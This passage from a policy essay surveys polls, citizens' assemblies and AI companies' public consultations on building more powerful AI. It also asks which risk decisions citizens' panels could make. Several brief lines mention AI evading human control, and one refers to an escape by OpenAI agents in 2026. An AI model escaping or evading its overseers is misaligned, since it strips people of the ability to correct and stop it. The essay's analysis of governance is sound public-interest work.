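- Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in the same month and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it.
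- Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill within days of its announcement. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.
- The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls Americans about regulating AI, questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. They came from panels that people choose to join. The results are in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

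The institute's poll is the most useful of these for deciding whether to build more powerful AI, because respondents had to choose between policies. Between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose standards, 8% chose no regulation and 14% were unsure. Between standards and a ban on AI more powerful than today's, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. Between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. The answers consistently rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last.

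### The alternatives change the answer

Support for a ban on more powerful AI was three times as high in one of the AI Policy Institute's questions as in another, although the same people answered both on the same day. The spread is even wider across polls:

| Choice put to respondents | Date | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | June 2026 | 21% |
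| Never develop superhuman AI, or one of several milder positions | Autumn 2025 | 30% |
| Favour or oppose companies building superintelligent AI | September 2026 | 58% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | June 2026 | 63% |
| Support or oppose an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Autumn 2025 | 64% |
| Support or oppose a temporary pause plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | September 2026 | 68% |
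| Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | June 2026 | 82% |

Polls support both the claim that four fifths of voters want to hold back smarter-than-human AI and the claim that only a fifth want a ban. More people generally choose to stop when the alternative is to do nothing, or when the question names no alternative. Some of the spread arises because the pollsters sampled different populations, and opinion may also have changed between the first poll and the last.

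The Sanders–Casar question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so a voter who liked the pause but disliked the ban had to accept or reject both. That voter would probably have chosen standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

The standards option required companies to build guardrails that would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control. Anyone who took that at face value was choosing between safe AI and no new AI, so it is surprising that as many as 21% chose the ban. The choice didn't cover what companies should do if nobody yet knows how to make such guardrails work. The question behind the 82% result comes closest to asking this, but its wording makes disagreement sound reckless. So does the wording of the question in which 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The institute notes that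 researchers still regard reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. It reads these answers as meaning that companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control.

Media polls show the same effect. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll did not offer stopping as a choice. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

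### Who paid for the poll

Organisations with a stake in the answer paid for many of these polls. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the AI Policy Institute's title, *The AI Safety Majority*, makes its interpretation of the data clear. The Cicero Institute is a think tank that warns against overregulation, and its *Voters Weigh in on AI and America’s Future* says "the data is clear" that Americans want protection from harm without stifling progress.

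A sponsor can usually get the answer it wants by choosing the questions, without inventing anything. Both kinds of sponsor may be describing the same people, since most Americans like AI's benefits, fear its dangers and support rules. The best check is to compare sponsored polls with those from news organisations, which have less interest in a particular answer. AP-NORC, CBS News and Fox News all found majorities for going more slowly or carefully, so that finding does not depend on the sponsor. A majority for stopping appears only under some wordings, and mostly in polls run by advocates or communications firms.

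### Worried, but more worried about other things

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 25% of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and included AI in their top two.

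Other polls have found the same gap. In March 2026, 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI (Quinnipiac 2026). In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last of 13 issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold 2026) reports that voters in both parties nonetheless wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. The September poll's sponsor was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent money to defeat.

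"Don't care" is probably too strong. People who expect a disaster they can't prevent may reasonably vote on the price of food. It is also easy to call an outcome "likely" in a survey, and some of the 27% may only have meant that it worries them. The Argument offers a third explanation, that the danger seems theoretical to people until they see it in their own lives. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls before 2022 showed that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn Roe v. Wade, but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans once the court did so.

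Polls show less about low-priority issues because a slightly different question can change the answers of people who have thought little about the subject, as the range from 21% to 82% suggests. Politicians also have little reason to act on an opinion that won't decide anyone's vote. But a company can't conclude that people who don't vote on AI have accepted it, just as a patient who worries more about the rent than about an operation hasn't agreed to the operation.

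### Whom people trust to decide

The Future of Life Institute's survey also asked who should determine "whether and how" to develop advanced AI. Respondents' first choice was international scientific organisations, with national regulators a close second, then independent scientific organisations. The companies came fourth, except among people with low quiz scores, who put them first.

This seems to contradict the Bores poll, in which voters wanted the public to decide. The two results are compatible if people want experts to judge the technology on the public's behalf, as most countries do when approving medicines. The results may also just reflect the options offered, because few people will choose billionaires over the public. Neither result supports leaving the decision to companies.

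Voters also have little faith in the politicians who would have to make the decision. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. Balara found little agreement among voters on who should regulate AI. The strongest argument for letting governments decide is that they are elected, and distrust of both parties complicates that argument.

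### Do the polls show consent?

Even a large majority in favour of building superhuman AI would not have amounted to informed consent. People answering an online survey have perhaps a minute to think about the question, and answering no does not stop development.

Polls show more clearly that people have not agreed to more powerful AI than that they want it permanently banned. A company that claims public agreement needs evidence of it, but in the most detailed survey only 16% accepted the development of superhuman AI on current terms, far short of the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence demands. The case for a permanent ban is weaker than its advocates sometimes claim, because many people who support a pause want it to end once AI is safe, and most prefer strict rules to a ban when offered the choice.

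Older people seem to disagree with Bostrom's argument that they have more to gain than young people from an early launch of superintelligence. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. People over 55 were also overrepresented among those who opposed superhuman AI under present conditions. They may never have considered that it could lengthen their lives, or they may care more about the world they will leave behind than Bostrom assumes in his calculation.

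Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, so it covers about 4% of the people whom a catastrophe could kill.

### When people hear both sides

For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to get past first reactions by briefing respondents before they answered. Over 20 minutes, 1,202 adults from online panels went through background, proposals, and arguments for and against. One proposal would require new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, to pass tests before anyone could use them. The report includes the whole questionnaire.

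Most respondents found the arguments on both sides convincing, with 77% to 84% convinced by each of the five arguments for testing and 59% to 69% by each of the five against. After hearing both sides, 79% favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Support for regulation therefore does not depend on people being unaware of the arguments against it. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, concluded that Americans are wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI.

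The briefing mentioned that some experts fear highly capable AI could escape human control, and that long-term concerns would be covered later. On international dangers, the questionnaire covered a treaty on autonomous weapons, which 74% supported. None of its 40 questions was about whether anyone should build uncontrollable AI or systems that might lead to it.

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll that James Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025. Unlike respondents to the Maryland survey, who read alone, the participants discussed proposals together. The lab recruited 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, along with control groups of 273 and 67. The proposals came from Colorado's law on consumers and AI and included the duties of companies that develop or use AI to make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare.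 The law concerns predictive algorithms, such as those that screen tenants, and not the generative models behind chatbots.

The Colorado groups are small, with 52 participants and 67 people in the control group. Even if both were true random samples, a difference between them of less than about 18 percentage points could easily be due to chance. For the national groups, the threshold is about 9 points.

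### Forty citizens in Switzerland

Organisers at EPFL (a technical university in Lausanne) and the University of Geneva held a fuller citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they chose the participants. They sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office, and 734 people replied. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 to match the population as closely as possible on age, sex, education and political views.

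The lottery corrected some of the imbalance among the volunteers. People with university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final 40. The lottery could not correct for the roughly 90% of people who never replied, and the organisers suspect that many of them felt they didn't know enough about AI.

A Swiss survey with 734 replies provides some of the few figures from outside the United States. Respondents worried most about malicious uses, such as hacking (81% were very or extremely concerned), and fake content (77%), but 63% were also very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Only 10% had much trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities. When asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government,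 6% chose the companies and 27% didn't know.

The 40 members met over two weekends. They heard from experts and two members of parliament, sorted their concerns into eight groups, and cut these to five. They then drafted proposals and voted on which to keep, and the final report contains 20. Members wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit companies' ethical practices, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and more money for sports clubs and theatres so that people keep meeting in person.

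In a questionnaire at the end, members rated the neutrality of the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11. On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change. That change deserves some caution because the professor who gave the introductory talk works at the AI centre that organised and partly funded the event. The report's account of the expert sessions mentions the history of AI, its energy use, Swiss projects and national independence in technology, but not loss of control. If nobody raised that subject, members could not easily have noticed its absence when they rated the team's neutrality.

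### Other assemblies

The other deliberations covered narrower subjects. In Ireland, an organisation for patients, scientists and industry convened a jury of 24 people between September and December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that the jury made 25 recommendations, including a regulator with legal powers to license AI in healthcare and punish breaches, a separate commissioner to handle complaints, and backup plans for when systems fail. Its guiding principle was that AI should work alongside humans and never replace them.

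Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked residents in 2026 how the county government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 people drawn by lot met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (Sanford, 2026) puts the number approved at 29. The county council formally recognised the group's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*).

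In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, it convened 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss how Europe should approach AI. Brussels followed in autumn 2026 with an assembly of about 65 residents on digital technology that is sustainable and open to everyone (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

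### Nobody asked them whether to build

No organiser asked any of these groups whether anyone should build a more powerful AI model. The groups had time to study AI, but they considered how to use it, whom to protect from it and how to regulate it. The same is true of the forums that AI companies have sponsored, such as one on AI agents that Stanford ran in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. Polls have asked questions similar to whether to build more powerful AI, but the people who answered had no time to study the issue.

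Most of the organisers had a good reason not to ask whether frontier AI should be built, since nobody present could have carried out the decision. Snohomish County can decide what software its staff use, and an Irish jury can usefully advise the Irish health service, but neither place has a frontier developer to stop. The American federal government has never held an assembly on AI, and this reason does not apply to it, because it could stop a training run if Congress gave it the power.

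The Swiss case is more informative because the members set their own agenda. They chose research, education, work, copyright and responsible use as their five issues, not the development of more powerful AI, although 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were seriously worried about losing control of it. In the report's preamble, the members did say they wanted to limit AI systems' power to make decisions on their own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". But their only proposal about building models was for the government to fund more of it, with EPFL, the assembly's host, and Apertus, a Swiss language model, as examples of where the money could go. Apertus is far from the frontier, so the proposal is weak evidence of what the members would think of a much more capable system.

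The members may have thought about catastrophic risk and found it less pressing than jobs. The sessions may also have given them little reason to think about it, or they may have seen it as a matter for the US and Chinese governments. Organisers could find out by asking a similar group about catastrophic risk, with experts from both sides of the debate.

### Calls for more

Several groups want governments to hold larger deliberations on AI. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee made 85 recommendations in December 2025, including a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology. The committee repeated the call in its second report six months later. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice chair, James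 Geoghegan, who cites Ireland's past assemblies and an estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs. The committee wants the assembly to discuss AI policy and ethics and how the country should handle the transformation, a broad remit that assumes the transformation is coming.

The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens to deliberate as part of international AI governance. In July 2026, it published suggestions for including them in the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. An international assembly could include some of the billions of people whom American polls leave out.

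A British petition called for an urgent national citizens' assembly on AI and for the government to enact all of its recommendations. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* shows that the petition had 85 signatures when it closed on 24 September 2025, short of the 10,000 needed for a government response. This is weak evidence about public opinion, because most petitions fail for lack of publicity, but it fits the polls in which people worry about AI and give other issues priority.

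The petitioner came closer than the Irish committee to asking for a say in what companies build. The petition cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years. It called for citizens to decide how AI is developed, by whom and for what purposes, but did not include whether to develop it at all among those decisions.

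## How much say have AI companies given the public?

Since 2022, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have repeatedly asked the public for its views, surveying, interviewing or convening more than 140,000 people between them. Each company decided for itself what to do with the answers.

### Measuring how much a company hands over

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale called the Democracy Levels, which grades how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. It takes after the levels for self-driving cars, which run from a human doing all the driving to the car doing all of it. Two of the authors worked at Meta, one of the companies they grade. They illustrate each level with rules on how AI may persuade people. The last column below applies the same definitions to a go/no-go decision:

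| Level | What the company hands over | What it would mean for releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Executives decide |
| 1 | A chance to advise, when the company likes and on a question it chooses | A citizens' panel gives its view, and executives decide |
| 2 | The default decision, which the company can change or veto only under rules set beforehand | If the panel says no, the company holds the model back unless it can invoke one of those rules |
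| 3 | The final decision, with no veto as long as it is feasible | If the panel says no, the company holds the model back |
| 4 | Control over when to ask | Any model that passes a set capability threshold goes to a panel automatically |
| 5 | Control over the procedure itself | Democratic bodies set the threshold and decide how panels work |

Austria's referendum on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant was at Level 3, because politicians chose when to hold it but were bound by the result. South Korea's reactor poll came close, although only the president's promise made it binding. The British consultations on reactors reached Level 1 at most.

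A level describes one decision, not a whole company. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of a developer at Level 4 for its rules on model behaviour and Level 2 for its release decisions. A company could let the public write every rule for a chatbot's behaviour and still decide alone whether to build its successor.

The level also doesn't show how good the process is. The framework assesses that with a questionnaire, the Democratic System Card, which covers 13 qualities in three groups. Process quality includes whether the participants represent the population, understand the issue and have time to discuss it. Delegation covers whether the company has committed itself to the result and can legally do so. Trust covers whether the wider public knows about the process and outsiders can check it. The result is a judgement, not a number, about the highest level of power the process deserves,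 since a binding decision by a badly informed panel could be worse than advice from a good one.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles written by its own staff. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried using principles from the public instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

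For Anthropic's paper *Collective Constitutional AI*, a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because others had submitted off-topic statements in the pilots. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements on Polis, an open-source website for large online discussions, and could add their own statements after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements.

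The researchers then turned the statements into principles in four steps:

1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or impossible to carry out through this kind of training, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275.
2. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72, while one with 99% and 50% scored about 0.5, so a large majority could not simply outvote the smaller group.
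3. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they feared that training might fail on a very different list. The cut-off came out at 0.723, so the 0.72 statement would just have missed it.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

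During training, a separate AI model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better. Those choices teach the chatbot which kinds of answer to give. Anthropic trained two small models the same way, except that one used the public's constitution and the other used the staff's.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The two models scored about the same on a general knowledge test (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the staff's) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories tested, which included age, religion and disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but the staff's model slightly more harmless. The gap in harmlessness was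 only just statistically significant, and implies that raters would favor the staff's model in about 53 of every 100 comparisons on that measure.

Though it was built on public opinion, the public's model matched Americans' own answers to opinion surveys less well than the other model did, by two or three points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which doesn't answer surveys the way people do.

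The tests are weaker evidence than they look, because none of them measured whether a model followed its constitution. Anthropic also trained both models on prompts it had assembled for its own principles, a choice it calls "likely a mistake". The company doubts that anyone could have done the training without working closely with the method's inventors, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the exercise without a developer's help.

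Anthropic never turned the public's model into a product, but it did use one of the public's principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to train models it released. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise arguably moved Anthropic from Level 0 to Level 1 on this decision, and would have moved it to Level 2 if the company had set rules beforehand for accepting or rejecting the results.

Anthropic has since moved away from public input. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude. According to the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts, but none from Claude's tens of millions of users.

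### OpenAI after its ten grants

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to develop ways of asking the public how AI should behave. The teams tried methods ranging from deliberative polls to red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The programme itself belongs at Level 0, because the teams built prototypes and OpenAI did not put any of its decisions to them. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

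OpenAI later asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the exercise that followed. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

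The participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI drafted changes to the Model Spec from these disagreements and, after internal review, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

The 80% figure probably overstates how far the public endorsed the Model Spec. Participants never read it and weren't shown the final wording of the changes. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that did the ranking had already been trained on human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges these limits, and that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy. It also says it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. This process is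 Level 1, though it affected actual products more than Anthropic's experiment did.

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had written or rated for judging answers to 986 prompts. For instance, when a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, participants wanted the chatbot to warn about the legal risks. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tested the criteria on new answers and found that people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria help researchers study disagreement about chatbots, but they do not commit OpenAI to anything.

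In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in public feedback so that people keep control over what AI is used for and how it behaves. That control does not extend to whether to build it. In August 2026 the company also offered training and tools to bodies that oversee governments' use of AI in national security (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*). These bodies need the help, but they oversee governments, not OpenAI.

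### Meta's forums and the joint forum on agents

Meta has used James Fishkin's deliberative polls since 2022, when more than 6,300 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In a later poll on generative AI, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video in 166 small groups, according to Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses Fishkin's lab. Each country also had a control group. The questions included which sources chatbots should draw on, whether they should remember past conversations, and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them.

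Participants ended with a more positive view of AI, particularly those who had known little about it, and the attitudes of users and non-users converged. Landemore says Meta ran a further forum on generative AI in 2024. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's AI forums at Level 1 because the results only inform the company's policies and products.

Meta has given up more power over content moderation. Its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that was not designed to represent the public, rules on whether particular posts may stay on its platforms, and Meta has to comply. Ovadya and colleagues put those rulings at Level 4 but the Board's advice on general policy at only Level 1. So a technology company can bind itself to an outside body's decisions, at least on matters as small as a single post.

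In November 2025 Stanford organised the Industry-Wide Forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta was the only one of the five main American frontier developers to take part. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents after reading briefing papers that academics and non-profits had checked for balance. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, though less so if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

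Neither company executive quoted in the announcement promised a specific change. Joelle Pineau of Cohere said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that Cohere would not have to change much to follow them. The forum therefore belongs at Level 1 at best. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced a 2026 round, again on AI agents, with more companies and a wider scope.

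### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer, a version of Claude that asked set questions and followed up on the answers. The company had already tested the interviewer on 1,250 professionals. In one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. One question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted the replies into categories.

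Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the largest group of respondents, 19%, wanted AI to help them do better work. Of all respondents, 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they hoped for. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and a loss of human autonomy (22%).

Many people took part, but the process reaches only Level 0 because nobody was trying to reach a collective decision. Each person described their hopes and fears, and Anthropic's model summarised them. The sample also left out everyone who doesn't use Claude, who are probably the least likely to think AI's benefits are worth the danger.

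Anthropic reached non-users through a survey of 51,993 Americans by the polling company YouGov, published in June (Anthropic, 2026). When respondents chose from a list the top three ways to ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest, 47% included holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% putting safety before growth, and 27% slowing AI development for safety. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts. People who used AI daily both at work and at home were much less likely to say that development should slow or stop, which is another reason not to treat the opinions of Claude's users as those of the public.

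### How a model behaves, not whether to build it

Anthropic's survey came closest to asking whether to build frontier AI, but slowing down was one item on a list and no decision depended on the answer. In the other exercises, companies asked how a chatbot or agent should behave or what people wanted from it, not whether to train or release a particular model.

Anthropic's method could not have handled an answer to that question. Every principle has to help a grader choose between two responses, which requires a model that already exists. If a participant had written "Companies should stop building more powerful AI", the moderators would have had to remove it as irrelevant or leave the researchers with a sentence they could not train on. The technique explains this limitation without any need to assume bad faith. Deliberative polls can handle such questions, as the South Korean poll did when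 it asked participants a yes-or-no question about two reactors. Meta and the other companies could have asked a similar question but did not.

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing a decision to the public is strongest when it affects outsiders who cannot easily opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. Their examples include the safety thresholds that increasingly capable models must meet before release. Companies have consulted people about chatbots' tone, though catastrophic risk fits these conditions better.

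Executives still set the risk tolerance themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes a recent interview in which Altman said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people having agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release safety tests and incident reports. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but a federal agency oversees that body, and Austin doubts that the AI companies' version will ever have similar oversight.

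### Market research, or a method that could grow?

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, says that OpenAI's programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good", mainly because the experiments had no connection to the company's release decisions. It adds that OpenAI assumed in its call for proposals that AI in its present form was here to stay. It makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's experiment, because the public's constitution affected only part of the training and participants had to accept the rest of the model as it was.

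The charge of market research fits some of the exercises better than others. It fits the 80,508 interviews well, since Anthropic calls them "user research" and says it will use the responses to improve its models and services. It also fits Meta's question about romantic chatbots, which any product team might ask. It is less fair to the 2023 constitution, because a company doing market research would not normally publish its data, its code and a list of its own doubtful judgement calls, or train a model to follow the answers, as Anthropic did. But both kinds of exercise leave the company free to ignore what people say, and that freedom separates Level 1 from Level 2.

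The Odyssean Institute also argues that the organisers gave participants too little context, citing some of the public's statements, such as "AI should be more convenient". It does not blame the participants. The criticism is reasonable, because participants had no expert briefing and did not talk to each other, and Huang and colleagues also recommend more time for deliberation.

Landemore agrees with such critics that the companies have done far too little, but she thinks their experiments prove that public input can work and can grow. Public input can even improve a model, since the public's principles produced less biased answers in Anthropic's experiment. OpenAI, Google and Meta can each reach around a billion people a month, which no government can match. She tells Amodei that the companies have a proof of concept but lack "the will to use it." She proposes a global consultation through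 the companies' own chatbots, followed by slower stages in which people deliberate with one another.

The experiments show that companies can collect opinions from tens of thousands of people, and that a few thousand can hold a structured discussion online. They don't show that a company will follow a result that goes against its interests, because no company has agreed in advance to do so. In a consultation run through chatbots, the companies whose conduct is in question would also do the interviewing and summarising. Landemore accepts that AI models tend to flatten differences between cultures, and that the results would have limited legitimacy until people had deliberated on them.

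Ovadya and colleagues defend starting small, because organisations need practice and attempting too much at once can backfire. They also reject relying on government regulation alone, because companies have more of the relevant information and can act faster, and some governments are themselves undemocratic. These are good reasons for companies to experiment, but the experiments should then give the public more influence. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic went from consulting 1,002 people about its constitution to interviewing 80,508 about their hopes, while the public's influence over the constitution fell.

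A company that wanted to go further could start with a decision where it could accept any outcome, such as a disputed rule about political content, and promise beforehand to adopt whatever a representative panel decided. Such a promise would be much harder to keep for a frontier model. Investors have spent billions by the time a model is ready for release, and if one company obeyed a panel that said no, its rivals could still build.

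## Which parts of the decision can citizens judge?

A company that promised to obey a citizens' panel on whether to release a model would be asking the panel to estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe and how much good it might do, and then to judge whether the good is worth the danger. Other industries separate estimating a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues apply to frontier AI, analysts estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm, and the organisation then compares the estimate with its criteria for acceptable risk. Citizens have no special skill at making these estimates, but they have as much standing as experts to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

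Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides AI governance among citizens’ assemblies, specialists and officials. Assemblies would declare in advance what society values and how much risk it will bear. After an incident, specialists would diagnose what went wrong, because that takes speed, technical knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. Officials would choose the emergency response within limits that an assembly had helped to set, and an assembly could later review whether they had acted properly.

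This scheme mostly concerns what happens once a model exists. A decision to build also depends on forecasts of harm and benefit, which the essay does not assign to anyone. Adding them gives six tasks:

| Task | Better placed | What the others can add |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the probability of catastrophe | Experts | Citizens can ask why the experts disagree and who pays them |
| Judge the benefits | Both | Experts estimate how likely a cure is; citizens weigh what it is worth |
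| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Citizens | Experts explain what each limit would rule out |
| Set limits for emergencies in advance | Citizens | Experts describe what could go wrong and how fast |
| Diagnose an incident | Experts | Citizens can question the findings afterwards |
| Review officials' conduct | Citizens | Investigators establish what happened |

Facts and values are harder to separate than the table suggests. Experts cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe until someone decides what counts as one, for instance whether a lasting loss of human control belongs in the same category as a million deaths. Citizens also need facts to decide whether to refuse a model, since refusal protects people much less if a rival is about to train the same one.

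Xiyue's main precedent, the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, is also weaker than it looks. The government had already chosen an emissions target, and the convention had to find fair ways of meeting it. That task is closer to choosing safeguards than to choosing a risk tolerance.

Setting rules for emergencies in advance looks more practical. An assembly could decide that an official may order a company to shut down a runaway system at once, without a hearing, but that the order lapses after 30 days unless a judge renews it. Members would not need to know how the system escaped control. Organisers can use fiction to make such a situation vivid. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future*, for example, describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered an imaginary AI system for rationing electricity during a brownout.

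Reviews could cover only near misses and smaller disasters, because nobody would be left to review the worst catastrophes. A near miss also makes the people in charge look better than they should, so a fair review of the OpenAI agents' escape in 2026 would have to examine what executives knew beforehand.

### When experts say 0.1% to 5%

Suppose a company plans a new model and asks ten experts how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. Their answers range from 0.1% to 5%. Real estimates differ by at least as much.

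An assembly cannot tell which expert is right, but it may not have to. It can choose a limit, the highest probability of catastrophe that it would accept for the benefits on offer:

| Assembly's limit | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 5% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Acceptable | Acceptable | Build |
| 1% | Acceptable | Too high | Depends on who is right |
| 0.01% | Too high | Too high | Do not build |

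With a limit of 10% or 0.01%, the experts' disagreement makes no difference. With a limit of 1% it does, but members may be able to decide without settling it. If they think the lowest and highest estimates, 0.1% and 5%, are equally likely to be right, they face a risk of 2.55%, well over their limit. They should refuse the model if they give the higher estimate more than about an 18% chance of being right, because 0.1% × 0.82 + 5% × 0.18 is about 1%. Members might reach that view just by questioning both experts and finding both credible.

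The assembly could also decide who has to prove what. It might require the company to bring the highest credible estimate below the limit, or let training start if the experts agree on a test that would change their minds. It could decide whether the limit covers one model or every model the company ever builds.

It could not settle whether a safeguard works, or whether the true risk lies between 0.1% and 5%. All ten experts could be wrong in the same direction.

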